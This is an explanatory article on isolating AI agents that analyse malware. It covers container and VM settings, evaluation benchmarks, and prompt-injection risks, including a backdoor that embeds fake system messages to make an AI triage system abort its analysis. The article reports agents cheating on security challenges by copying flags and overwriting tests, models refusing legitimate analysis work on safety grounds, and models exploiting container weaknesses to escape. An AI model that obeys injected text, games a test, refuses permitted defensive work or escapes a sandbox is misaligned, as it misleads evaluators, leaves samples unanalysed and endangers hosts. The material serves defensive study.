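# Sandboxing AI agents that analyse live malware

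## What the agent, the malware sample and the sandbox each do

Malware analysis means examining malicious software to find out what it does and how defenders can recognise it. The file being examined is called the sample. In static analysis, analysts read the sample's headers, embedded text and code without running it. In dynamic analysis, they run the sample and record what it does to files, processes and the network. Each deliberate run is called a detonation. Many samples are live malware, meaning that they still work and can do harm if they run. Analysts therefore keep them in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the network and to the machine it runs on (the host).

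Agents now do part of this work. An agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses a command or tool and reads the result, until it has an answer or has used up its budget. The model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, passes its commands into the sandbox, returns the results, sets limits and keeps logs.

In a traditional sandbox, only the sample was untrusted. An agent can issue its own commands, and it chooses them after reading text that a malware author may have written. The sandbox therefore has to confine both the agent and the sample, and the resulting analysis still has to be trustworthy.

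### One analysis from file to report

REMnux is a free Linux toolkit with more than 200 programs for analysing malware. Lenny Zeltser writes in *REMnux v8* that he first released it in 2010, when he needed to package his utilities for teaching. Version 8 adds a server that connects agents to the toolkit through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI assistants use to call outside tools.

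Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* divides the work into four roles. The analyst frames the questions, checks the findings and decides what to pursue. The agent plans the investigation, selects tools, interprets their output and writes code where no tool fits. The tool server turns the agent's requests into commands and supplies practitioners' knowledge, such as which tools suit each file type. REMnux is the disposable environment where the tools run. If a sample does something unexpected, the analyst discards the environment and starts over.

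*Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer*, a walkthrough on Zeltser's website, shows these roles in the analysis of a real sample. The file, cherome.exe, is a 26-megabyte Windows program presented as an installer for Google's Chrome browser. The agent downloaded it in a ZIP archive from the attacker's cloud storage and unpacked it. The agent used another call to get the file type and a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that other analysts can use to recognise the same file.

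For each such call, the model writes a request, the server translates it into a command on REMnux and captures the output, and the model reads that output before choosing its next call. *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code*, a Portland State University course page, emphasises that only text comes back from REMnux, while the sample stays there. Unless the model runs locally, that text then goes to the company that runs it. Zeltser advises analysts to choose a provider whose data handling they trust, since a sample may contain a victim's sensitive information.

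Next, a single call ran 16 tools over the file in about three minutes. Detectors wrongly matched the file to AutoIt, a scripting language, and UPX, a common program compressor, and the unpacking tools for both formats failed. The file came from Gentee, an obscure installer framework. Another tool labelled 99.64% of the file as encrypted data, but the agent later identified that data as a compressed archive. The useful results included the names of three files that the installer would drop on a victim's machine.

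At this point an agent would often turn to a decompiler, a program that translates machine code into something like the code a programmer writes. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) found that all the agents it examined decompile programs, most commonly with Ghidra and IDA Pro. But nearly the whole sample was packed into an archive, so a decompiler would have had little code to translate. The agent used an emulator instead. An emulator imitates enough of a processor and of Windows to step through a program's instructions without starting the program as a real process. In 11 seconds it traced 62 calls to Windows functions, in which the program checked its own size, unpacked a helper library and wrote it to a temporary folder. Then the emulation halted. The agent looked up the Gentee archive format online, wrote a parser for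 it in Python, ran the parser on REMnux and recovered the sizes and checksums of the three files.

The agent finished its report after 27 tool calls and about ten minutes. It classified the sample as "malicious" and described three components: a genuine Chrome installer used as a decoy, a Cloudflare network tunnel through which the attacker could control the machine, and a script to coordinate them. The report also listed the hashes and addresses that defenders can search for.

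The agent never unpacked the three files, because every standard method it tried failed on their compression, and the emulation ended before the installer would have written them. Its verdict is plausible, but it inferred what the files do from their names, their sizes and their place in the installer. A file named ChromeSetup.exe inside a fake Chrome installer is quite likely a decoy, but malware authors choose their own file names. Zeltser tells analysts to treat an agent's conclusions as hypotheses to verify, which here would mean unpacking or running those three files.

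REMnux is a Linux system, and its documentation describes the usual setup for running Windows malware as a separate Windows machine on an isolated network. Zeltser's *Free Toolkits and Frameworks for Malware Analysis* lists CAPEv2, the most widely used open-source platform for running malware automatically, and DRAKVUF Sandbox, which observes the malware from outside the Windows system it runs in. Both automatically run a sample and report on its file, registry, network and process activity. An agent can read such a report without sharing an environment with the running malware.

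### Where the sandbox ends

Analysts can run REMnux as a container, which shares the host's kernel, or as a virtual machine, which has its own. The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages memory, files and devices for every program. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Linux features such as namespaces and cgroups typically impose the restrictions, according to Red Hat's *MCP security logging and runtime security measures*. Containers start from an image, a fixed, read-only set of files. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

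Zeltser writes that "container or VM isolation is the primary security boundary" for the server, and the REMnux project has built it that way. The server lets the agent delete files, install software, obtain administrator rights and pass downloaded text to an interpreter. It blocks little except a few commands that would wipe the whole session, such as formatting the disk. The developers reason that the environment is disposable, so there is no point in restricting what happens inside it.

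Radey and colleagues regard this kind of freedom as a weakness. They found that existing agent systems commonly let the model execute any command it chooses, and they argue that somebody could craft a program to exploit this, though they do not demonstrate it. The two positions are closer than they look, because letting the agent run any command inside the sandbox is defensible as long as the sandbox encloses everything the agent can reach. Whether it does depends on where the analyst places each component.

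In the simplest REMnux setup, the assistant program, the tool server and the analysis tools all run in the same virtual machine. The assistant program and the server together form the harness, so the harness runs inside the sandbox with the sample. According to REMnux's documentation, this machine needs internet access unless the model runs locally. Alternatively, the assistant program and the server can run on the analyst's workstation and send only commands into REMnux, which then doesn't need internet access.

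That arrangement adds a risk, because the server now runs outside the isolation while handling file names that come from inside it. An earlier version of the server passed those names through a command shell, so on a Windows workstation a malicious name could run as a command on the host. The REMnux developers removed the shell because escaping dangerous characters had silently failed on that one platform. They also warn that the tool that uploads samples can read any file the analyst's account can read, unless the analyst confines it to one folder. A misled agent could therefore copy a private key from the workstation into REMnux. Neither problem involves a breach of the container, so the container is the primary security boundary but not the only one.

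*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes a stricter division. It tests agents on small practice programs for reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its compiled form). David and Gervais say it is not a malware benchmark, but its layout also applies to malware analysis. Calls to the model run on the host. Every command the model requests runs in a container with no network, where the agent can read the task and write to a single working directory. The correct answers and the credentials for the model stay outside the container.

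### Three sources of trouble

The most familiar risk is the sample's code. If it runs, it can destroy files, steal credentials or attack other machines without any help from the model. An agent can also add to the dangerous code in the sandbox. In *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, another walkthrough on Zeltser's site, the agent worked out how a script assembles a hidden program from fragments, then wrote Python to do the same. This produced the actual malicious payload, a 1.1-megabyte executable that would normally exist only briefly on a victim's disk. The analysis was sound, but it left a more dangerous file in the sandbox than the one it started with.

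Text in the sample can cause trouble even if the sample never runs. Analysis tools extract readable text from a file and return it to the model, which may treat some of it as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a backdoor for Apple computers, found in June 2026, that contains 38 fabricated "system" messages meant to make an AI system that sorts incoming samples abort its analysis or refuse to continue. The messages are good evidence of the malware author's intent, but not that the attack worked against any particular system. Allowing only text to leave REMnux does not prevent prompt injection, because the attack needs only text.

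The agent can also make mistakes and take shortcuts without an attacker's involvement. David and Gervais report that some agents trust a decompiler's output too readily, and some find the decisive piece of code but keep exploring until time runs out. When asked to write a program that generates valid keys for any user name, some agents produce one that works only for the example they were given.

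Shortcuts are different, because the agent reaches the right answer by a method the task didn't intend. Researchers often test security agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent should recover a secret string (the flag) by solving a technical problem. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate on one set of challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it had web access. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it looked up a published solution. Legitimate use of the web may explain some of the rise. Cheating seems rarer elsewhere. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit in which 16 of 464 successful runs on Cybench, another set of security challenges, had relied on public solutions or on overwriting the tests.

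### Three things to protect

A sandbox builder has to protect three things, and no single barrier protects them all. The first is the host and everything beyond it, including the analyst's files and credentials, the local network and other people's machines. The second is the integrity of the analysis, or whether the report is true of the sample. The third applies only when someone is testing a model, and it is the validity of the score, or whether the score measures the ability it is meant to measure.

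Isolation protects the host, but it doesn't stop malware from misleading the agent. Suppose that the backdoor in SentinelLABS's report is analysed in a well-built virtual machine and its fabricated messages work as intended. The host stays secure because no process escapes and no packet leaves, but the model reads the messages and abandons the analysis, so a working backdoor goes without a verdict.

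Safeguards for the analysis improve its accuracy but do not contain the malware. The REMnux server labels the capabilities that its tools detect according to the strength of the evidence. A match on program instructions counts as evidence that the code is present, though not that it runs, while a match on stray text alone counts as weaker evidence. The server also describes routine findings as "notable" where other tools would call them "suspicious", because models tend to turn labels like "suspicious" into confident verdicts of malware. Both measures should make the report more accurate, but neither would hinder a sample that the agent had started or reveal that a model under test had found its answer on the web.

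Scores also need protection. David and Gervais judge each answer with an oracle, a checking program that the agent cannot reach. For the key-generation tasks, the oracle tries user names that the agent has never seen, which catches scripts that fit only a single example. But the oracle has to run the agent's script to judge it. The risk is small with harmless practice programs. With live malware, the oracle would need its own sandbox, because the scoring step would otherwise become a way out of the first one.

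An oracle also cannot tell how the model reached a correct answer. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges and also asked them for the flags given only each challenge's description. Models could reproduce flags from picoCTF, a public competition, without seeing the program, but showed minimal recall for the NYU-CTF collection. Most successes also held up when the challenges were renamed or reworded, so the models were doing real analysis as well. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the picoCTF challenges and 48% of the NYU-CTF ones under the same basic prompt, but the gap does not show how much memory contributed, because the picoCTF challenges are also easier. Cutting off network access would not have helped separate recall from analysis, because the remembered flags were in the model before the container started.

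## Deciding whether the agent reads, emulates or runs the sample

An analyst can give an agent a written record of what a sample did, access to a machine where the sample is running, or something in between. The choice largely determines how much isolation the system needs, since an agent that never receives the file cannot start it by accident. The table lists five options, from least to most dangerous.

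| What the agent gets | What it can find out | What can go wrong | Isolation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a detonation done elsewhere | The behaviour that the sandbox recorded | Missing evidence, hostile text in the report | Strict for the detonation machine, ordinary for the agent |
| The file, for static analysis | Code and embedded text, including code that never ran | Accidental execution, a file that exploits an analysis tool | A disposable container or virtual machine with no network |
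| An emulator for parts of the file | Decrypted text, unpacked code, the output of single functions | Incomplete emulation, a tool that runs the code for real | As for static analysis, with limits on time and memory |
| A synthetic implant that runs | How well the agent understands malicious behaviour, checked against a known answer | Bugs in the implant, shortcuts to a high score | A container with no network and a separate grader |
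| Live malware that runs | What the real sample does | Damage, theft, attacks on other machines, a sample that hides its behaviour | A dedicated virtual machine with a simulated network and the agent outside it |

### Reading a report of a detonation

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reports alone. Researchers from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran public Windows malware in CrowdStrike's Falcon Sandbox, then gave the models the logs and 609 multiple-choice questions. A question could have several correct options, and a model scored only if it chose exactly those options. Models answered between about 23% and 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.63% for random guessing. The models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting result is that shortening the reports barely changed the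 scores, although many reports were near or above 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes).

In a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *LLM-Based Autonomous Agents for Dynamic Malware Analysis*, Crull (2026) shortened reports much further. Crull ran 1,082 malicious and 762 benign Windows programs in CAPEv2 and used Qwen3-4B, a small model that organisations can run themselves, to classify each one. A script reduced the raw reports from between 2 and 11 million lines to about 5,500, keeping the top three levels of the process tree, the domains the program looked up and CAPEv2's own behavioural alerts, most severe first. The model ran on a university computing cluster, away from the malware.

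Qwen caught 73.01% of the malware, but only 60.91% of the programs it called malicious really were. Malware made up 58.7% of the dataset, so a program that labelled every file as malicious would have had almost the same precision and caught everything. These figures imply that Qwen flagged about two thirds of the benign programs. It often treated ordinary behaviour, such as loading a shared library, as evidence of malice. When Crull added "inconclusive" as a verdict, more correct answers than wrong ones changed to it. The model was small and the reports were heavily cut, so the result is a warning about this pipeline more than about reading reports in general.

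An agent that only reads the sandbox's report can't recover what the sandbox missed. *MARS* (2026), which scores a model's claims about malware against evidence, uses optional dynamic runs of 60 seconds each. Malware that waits two minutes before acting would leave little for the model to read. The report can also carry prompt injection in the file names, domains and commands that the malware's author chose.

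Isolation is simple by comparison, because the agent needs no connection to the detonation machine. That machine still needs full protection, and only the report should reach the agent. CAPEv2 also saves files it extracts during a run, so copying its whole results folder would give the agent malware as well as the report.

### Static analysis

An agent that has the file itself can examine code that a detonation never triggered, such as a backdoor that does nothing until it receives a secret message the sandbox never sends. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, built the BinaryAudit benchmark around this case. They added backdoors to open-source network servers, compiled them and asked agents to find the malicious function using Ghidra, Radare2 (another reverse-engineering toolkit) and standard command-line tools.

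In one task, the backdoor ran any command that arrived in an undocumented web header. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes. The agent searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing, then listed the system functions that each library imported. One library imported a function that runs shell commands, and the agent traced it to the code that read the header.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original results but found only 49% of the backdoors. In one case it missed, the researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a common server for assigning network addresses, so that it would run commands sent by any client. The agent found the function and saw it start a shell, but took this for dnsmasq's normal script feature and didn't check where the command came from. Familiarity with dnsmasq's normal behaviour seems to have hurt here, because it suggested an innocent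 explanation.

Across models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false report of a backdoor. Quesma's later leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that models with similar detection rates can have different false positive rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a 17% false positive rate, while a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% and raised no false alarms. The leaderboard has only 33 tasks in total, so this result does not establish that Codex would raise no false alarms on thousands of clean files. The leaderboard also has no scores for the strongest models of autumn 2026.

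Static analysis is weaker against deliberately obscured programs, and BinaryAudit's backdoors were not obscured. Radey and colleagues cite an experiment in which two common ways of scrambling a program's control flow each cut successful decompilation by more than 70%.

Static analysis also carries a risk that the sample will run. The agent has the file and a command line, so one command, issued by mistake or because of text in the sample, may be enough. Removing the file's execute permission helps prevent accidents, but an agent with administrator rights can restore it. Decompilers and unpackers also read data that the attacker controls, and a bug in one could let a malformed file run code. The container or virtual machine should therefore be strong enough to contain a running sample, even if nobody intends to run it.

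### Emulating parts of the sample

Emulation suits short pieces of code whose result matters more than their side effects, such as a routine that decrypts a list of server addresses. The agent reads the result from the emulator's simulated memory. Emulation is limited by how much of the surrounding system the emulator imitates. If it halts as it did in the Chrome installer analysis, the agent should report that it has no evidence of what the program does after that point.

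The emulator can run on a separate machine from the agent. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark that includes firmware (a device's built-in software) for a fictional secure chip. The agent connects to a remotely hosted emulator and can send it up to 5,000 commands per session. The scoring code also runs in the emulator, where the agent can't read it. The same layout would work for malware, since code that broke out of the emulator would still be on a different machine from the agent's tools and notes.

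For its other programs, SRE-Bench gives agents a container that includes Unicorn, which emulates a processor, and angr, which can work out which inputs lead to which parts of a program. The container also includes the debugger GDB, as well as strace and ltrace, which record a program's system and library calls. These last three tools normally start the program as a real process. A builder who wants to allow emulation but forbid execution therefore has to check each tool, because an agent may switch from emulating a program to running it without any change in its instructions.

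### Running a harmless implant

The main part of SRE-Bench tests whether agents can understand software they have never seen. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which average about 16,900 lines of code and include network protocols, games, file compressors, malware and firmware. They compiled the programs in different ways and protected some versions with 44 custom anti-analysis techniques. This produced 262 program files, called instances, with six tasks each.

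Keeping the benchmark's compressor private matters because a model can recognise public code instead of analysing it. Spence and colleagues tested this with a compressor that differed from a public one by about 200 lines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every version for two or three dollars each. On the benchmark's own compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly ten times the cost.

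Four of the programs are synthetic implants, programs that imitate malware on a Linux machine without doing real harm. Each simulates six kinds of malicious behaviour:

- disguising its process
- surviving a restart
- mining cryptocurrency
- encrypting files for ransom
- contacting a control server
- spreading to other machines

The sample writes files only under one sandbox folder, communicates only within the machine and scrambles only marked test files. The agent's defensive task is to write a cleanup tool that removes the infection and leaves the user's data alone.

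The grader first plants harmless files, some of which closely resemble the implant's, and records the state of the sandbox. It then infects the sandbox, records what the implant changed, runs the agent's tool and compares the result with both records. The agent earns a point for each behaviour only if its tool removes the malicious traces, preserves the harmless ones and stops the behaviour from returning. A tool that alters anything that existed before the infection scores zero. File names, ports and keys change on each attempt, so a tool can't succeed with a fixed list. The grader runs the tool in its own container with no network.

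The researchers shaped some of these rules by letting agents attack the benchmark. In what they call reward-hacking audits, they gave unfinished tasks and the real grader to agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, and looked for points earned without reverse engineering. One agent found a hidden behaviour by searching for its name, which the developers had left in the program as readable text. The developers removed the name and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak. The audits also exposed cleanup tools that deleted everything, so the grader now protects harmless files. Such audits can't prove that no shortcuts remain.

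Spence and colleagues ran eight models with the providers' safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours. The percentages below cover only runs the grader could score.

| Model | Runs scored, out of 262 | Fully solved | Mean score on malware, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 (82.3%) | 5.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 (31.5%) | 2.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 (26.9%) | 0.19 |

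GPT-6 Astra does lead, but the 82.3% figure overstates its performance. The model often refused on safety grounds, and none of its runs on games or firmware produced a score. It solved about 57% of all 262 instances. A refusal is also a failure for a defender, because the sample remains unanalysed.

The protective techniques separated the models more than any other factor. With the same compiler settings, they cut the mean score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 to 2.50 and that of Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.33 to 0.32, but lowered GPT-6 Astra's by only 0.10 points. Real malware often has similar protection, so a test on unprotected programs could badly overestimate how well most models would analyse it.

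In a separate evaluation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran without safeguards or budget limits. GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 88.0% of instances in a single attempt. Its pass@4, the share of instances that at least one of four attempts solved, was 99.2%. But on 69 instances it produced both correct and incorrect answers, and only the private grader could tell them apart. An analyst choosing between four different cleanup tools for an infected machine has no such grader. Customers also can't buy the models with these settings, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can submit models for testing but can't inspect the tasks.

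Some failures occurred because the agent misunderstood the task. Adding one sentence about how the grader judges cleanup raised Claude Opus 5.5's score across the whole benchmark from 76.3% to 82.1%. Anyone who tests an agent on malware should therefore check that the instructions are clear before attributing a failure to the agent's analysis.

A harmless implant tests the agent but hardly tests the sandbox, because it never tries to leave its folder or reach another machine. A sandbox with a serious security flaw could run the whole benchmark without an incident. The implant's control server is a stand-in that never sends a second program to run. The implant is also a Linux program, while the malware in both CyberSOCEval and the Delft study ran on Windows.

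The benchmark includes some resistance to analysis. Its protective code can react to a debugger by quitting as though it had finished normally. The researchers also tried embedding polite notices that asked AI systems not to analyse the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the notices as inert, and in one setup the notices helped the agent find the protected code. This is only weak evidence that agents would resist the fabricated system messages in SentinelLABS's sample, because those were written to deceive.

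An implant's confinement also depends on its own code, and a bug could break it, so the container still needs to block network access and hold no valuable files.

### Running live malware

Running the real sample shows what it does, including behaviour that stays hidden until it unpacks itself in memory. Running it also brings every risk that the implant's designers removed, and the sample may interfere with the tools that record it.

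A Linux container is unsuitable for running Windows malware because it shares the host's Linux kernel, and Windows programs need the Windows kernel and libraries. They also use a different file format. Wine, a compatibility program, can translate many Windows requests into Linux ones, but malware may behave differently under it. Wine is also not a security barrier, because it runs the sample's instructions directly on the processor with access to the user's files. The usual solution is a Windows virtual machine, which can itself run inside a container. Linux malware needs neither Wine nor a virtual machine, so an agent studying it in a Linux container can start it with one command.

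Crull nested two virtual machines on a Windows 11 laptop. The outer one ran Ubuntu Linux and CAPEv2, and the inner one ran Windows 10 and was the only place where samples ran. Malware that escaped the inner machine would have reached Ubuntu, not the laptop. INetSim, a program that imitates internet services, answered the malware's requests, so CAPEv2 could record the malware's network activity without letting it reach real servers. After each sample, CAPEv2 restored the Windows 10 machine to a saved state.

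While removing unneeded features from the Windows machine, Crull broke the control over Windows Update. Any restart would then have triggered an update and undone much of his work disabling the security features. He therefore had to leave out two more monitoring programs, Procmon and Sysmon, which needed a restart. The lesson is to install and test every monitoring tool before saving the state that all later runs start from. Background activity from Windows also stayed in the reports.

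An agent could also control a debugger inside the Windows machine, pausing the sample at the right moment to read the unpacked program from memory, which a finished report may not contain. But this opens a channel between the agent and an infected machine, and malware there could falsify what the debugger returns. Models also take time to choose each step, and Radey and colleagues expect malware authors to use strict time limits to defeat them, though they don't measure this. For most questions it is safer to let the agent request a detonation and read the report, keeping direct control for cases where the report leaves a specific gap.

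### Sandbox evasion and the agent's own files

Malware often looks for signs that it is in a sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour if it finds them, a technique called sandbox evasion. A sample that does nothing malicious in a sandbox may therefore still be harmful, and an agent that reads only the sandbox report may wrongly classify it as benign.

Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, describe how the signs malware uses to detect a sandbox have changed. Early malware looked for traces of virtual machines, such as driver names. Later samples measured timing, then checked for evidence of ordinary use, such as browser history. Defenders responded by removing the traces, using physical machines and adding artificial usage history to their sandboxes. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass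 Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) presents a newer defence, a framework in which a language model writes pattern-matching rules that let a sandbox such as CAPE bypass the malware's evasion checks. The framework runs the sample repeatedly and uses the results of each run to improve the rules.

Sui and colleagues asked whether traces of AI software could be another sign that malware uses to tell real computers from sandboxes. They collected 450 traces that such software leaves on a computer, including settings folders, stored models and access keys. They ran harmless test programs in seven sandbox services and on three Windows computers with AI tools installed. Twelve traces appeared on the real computers and in none of the sandboxes, among them the settings folders of AI coding assistants and an OpenAI access key. The older checks for virtual machines worked poorly. On average, the real computers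 triggered more of them than the sandboxes did, partly because Windows 11 enables virtualisation features by default.

The study shows that malware could check for these traces, but it reports no confirmed use of such checks in real attacks. Its three reference computers had identical, powerful hardware, and many ordinary office computers would also lack the traces. Malware that ran only when it found them would therefore miss many potential victims.

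Despite this result, installing the agent in the detonation machine would do more harm than good. The agent's folders and keys would make the machine look more like a real developer's, but the sample could read any key available to the user account it runs under, and it could alter the agent's notes or tools. Sui and colleagues describe a second kind of attacker, who searches an infected computer for AI keys and local models to exploit. The agent's files could also reveal the analysis to the sample, for instance if they mentioned REMnux or the sample's hash.

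The agent's real files and keys should therefore stay out of the machine where live malware runs. If an investigation needs a machine that appears to be used for AI work, the builder can install ordinary AI tools there with worthless keys and no link to the agent. Empty folders won't pass a careful check. In Sui and colleagues' tests, simple checks of contents and format exposed four of five imitations, and the one that passed was a real folder left over from an earlier installation. A convincing imitation needs ongoing maintenance, which seems worthwhile only when there is reason to think a particular sample looks for these traces.

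## Configuring the container and the virtual machine around it

A program in a container is an ordinary Linux process restricted by several separate kernel features. A container engine such as Docker, which builds images and starts containers from them, turns on most of these features by default. It leaves some off unless the builder asks for them, and one careless option can disable several at once. A badly configured container still starts and runs its tools normally, so the builder gets no warning that part of the protection is missing.

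### What each mechanism denies a hostile process

Namespaces limit what a process can see. Each container gets its own list of running processes, its own tree of files and its own network interfaces, so malware inside it cannot find the analyst's password manager or read its memory. Docker describes namespaces in its documentation as the first and most straightforward form of isolation. Some things have no namespace, including the date and time, so a sample that managed to set the clock would set it for the host as well.

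Control groups cap the memory and processor time a process can use, so a program that endlessly copies itself can't freeze the host. They don't protect data. They can slow disk traffic but don't cap disk space, so a sample that unpacks to hundreds of gigabytes could still fill the host's disk.

Linux divides the powers of its administrator account, root, into about forty permissions called capabilities. By default, Docker gives each container only some of them, so root inside the container can't load a kernel module or mount a disk.

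A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file or start a process. A system-call filter (seccomp, on Linux) refuses some of these requests. Docker's default filter refuses about 44 of more than 300 calls, including those that set the clock and others whose flaws made it possible to break out of containers. The list grows as researchers find new flaws. Docker recently blocked containers from using the kernel's encryption interface because of a vulnerability catalogued in 2026, so two machines with identical settings but different versions of Docker may not offer the same protection.

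Running the agent and the sample under an ordinary account stops them from changing system files even inside the container. According to Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, this is the best way to prevent a process in a container from gaining extra privileges. If a tool needs root, a user namespace can map root in the container to an account with no privileges on the host. In Docker's example, the container's root is user ID 231072 on the host, which belongs to no real user, so a process that escaped the container would have almost no rights there. Docker leaves this mapping off by default.

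Containers started from the same image share its files. When a process changes a file, the kernel first copies it to a writable layer that belongs only to that container (copy-on-write). Malware that overwrites the decompiler therefore damages only its own container's copy, and the next container starts with the original. But the agent would keep using the damaged decompiler, and relying on its output, for the rest of the current run. A read-only root file system prevents this by stopping every process in the container from changing the installed tools.

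### A sound configuration, setting by setting

The settings below suit a container for static analysis with the tools already installed in the image.

| Setting in Docker | Loss it prevents | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| `--user` with an ordinary account | Changes to system files and other accounts' files | Tools that expect root |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Use of root's remaining powers if a process does become root | Packet capture inside the container |
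| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | An ordinary account becoming root through programs such as sudo | Installing software during a run |
| Default system-call filter left on | Access to kernel functions with a history of flaws | Little in static analysis |
| `--read-only` | A tampered tool that falsifies later steps, a full host disk | Tools that save settings beside their own files |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` with `noexec` and a size limit | A saved program starting by accident | Compiling and running small helper programs |
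| Sample folder mounted read-only | Loss or alteration of the original sample | Tools that unpack a file in place |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | One run freezing the host or starving other runs | Decompiling very large files |
| `--network none` | Contact with other machines | Downloads and online lookups |
| `--rm` | Leftovers reaching a later run | Recovery of evidence that nobody copied out |

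Some of these settings are much stronger in combination. `--tmpfs` creates a temporary folder in memory, and its `noexec` option makes the kernel refuse to start any program stored there, whatever the program's permissions. If the rest of the file system is read-only and the agent can't mount anything, it has nowhere to both save and run a compiled program. It can still write and run Python scripts, because the interpreter is already in the image and reads the script as data. A malicious script can run the same way, so this combination guards well against accidents but won't stop a determined attacker.

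Builders sometimes weaken a container to make a tool work. The debugger GDB and the system-call tracer strace both depend on a system call that Docker's filter blocks only on Linux kernels older than 4.8, released in 2016. Old guides therefore include instructions for turning the filter off. On a current machine, this removes all of the filter's protection for no benefit, because a debugger can already follow the programs it starts.

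Docker has no option that ends a container after a set time, so the harness has to do it. The timer should run outside the container, where the sample can't stop it.

These settings conflict with the REMnux server, which lets the agent become root and install whatever it needs. Ten fixed tools are enough for sorting many similar files, but the agent that analysed the fake Chrome installer had to improvise. If an agent needs root, the builder can turn on user namespaces, keep the other restrictions that still work and rely more on a virtual machine around the container. User namespaces are easiest to enable on a new installation, because turning them on hides all existing images and containers from Docker.

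NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* covers a related problem, coding agents that read hostile text on a developer's computer. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, considers it mandatory for the sandbox to block network access to arbitrary sites, writes outside the working folder, and writes to the agent's configuration files, even those inside the working folder. The rule on configuration files is the easiest to overlook. These files can name commands that the agent program runs when it starts, often outside the sandbox, so a malware sample that changed one could run a command on the analyst's computer without exploiting a kernel flaw. In a malware sandbox, the agent's configuration belongs on the harness's side, where neither the sample nor the agent's commands can reach it.

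NVIDIA's team also explains why the operating system should enforce these controls. A program that inspects each command before the agent runs it cannot monitor any other program that command starts, while a kernel restriction applies to every process in the sandbox. This supports the REMnux developers' decision to block very few commands and focus on isolation.

### Settings that undo the isolation

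A few options cancel most of this protection, so anyone who has to judge a sandbox should look for them before reading anything else.

Privileged mode is the most damaging container setting. According to Red Hat, it makes the engine start the container without any further security lockdown. In Docker, a privileged container gets all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, including its disks. People often turn it on because a tool fails without it. It is safer to find the permission or device that the tool needs and grant only that.

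Red Hat lists Docker's control socket among the things to consider when securing containers. Programs use this special file to send commands to the Docker engine, which normally runs as root. Docker points out that the engine can start a container with write access to the host's entire file system, so anyone who can use the socket effectively has root on the host. Agent systems are prone to exposing the socket because the harness has to start containers, and a builder who runs the harness in its own container may pass the socket in. If the agent's commands run in that same container, they can use the socket too.

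Even when only the harness has access to the Docker socket, it should start every container from a fixed template and let the model choose only the commands that run inside it. Docker warns that a service that creates containers on request must check its parameters carefully, because a crafted request could create any container. If the model can choose the image, the mounts or the options, the author of a sample that the model reads can choose them indirectly.

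A host mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the container. If the mount is writable, ransomware can encrypt everything in the folder without escaping the container. Builders usually add such a mount to collect results. It is safer for the harness to copy out a short list of named files after the run and treat them as hostile, because the sample may have written them.

Smaller exceptions can together weaken a container's isolation too. A container can share the host's list of processes or its network interfaces, run with its system-call filter set to "unconfined", or hold the capability SYS_ADMIN, which carries a large share of root's powers. Running `docker inspect` shows all of these settings for a running container, and is better evidence than the configuration file because someone may have added an option on the command line. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, in *Quantifying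 Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that language models can identify and exploit weaknesses of this general kind when researchers add them to a container.

### A sandbox for suspicious agent skills

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings of a sandbox in which an agent ran hundreds of possibly malicious agent skills. Skills are folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. A skill can be malicious without containing a malicious program, for example if it includes a written instruction to upload a password.

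The researchers ran each skill in its own Docker container on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine. They mounted the skill's files read-only and let the agent use a copy. Commands ran under an ordinary account called appuser. Claude Opus 4.8 read the instructions, made harmless dummy files where the skill needed input, and tried setup checks, dry runs and tests. Each skill got one attempt of at most 300 seconds. During each attempt, strace recorded system calls and tcpdump recorded network traffic. The sandbox also compared appuser's home folder and two folders for temporary files before and after the run.

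An ordinary account can write to few places outside the three monitored folders, so running the skills under one made the record of file changes more complete as well as limiting the damage. If the skills had run as root, a change to a system file would have appeared only in the much longer record of system calls.

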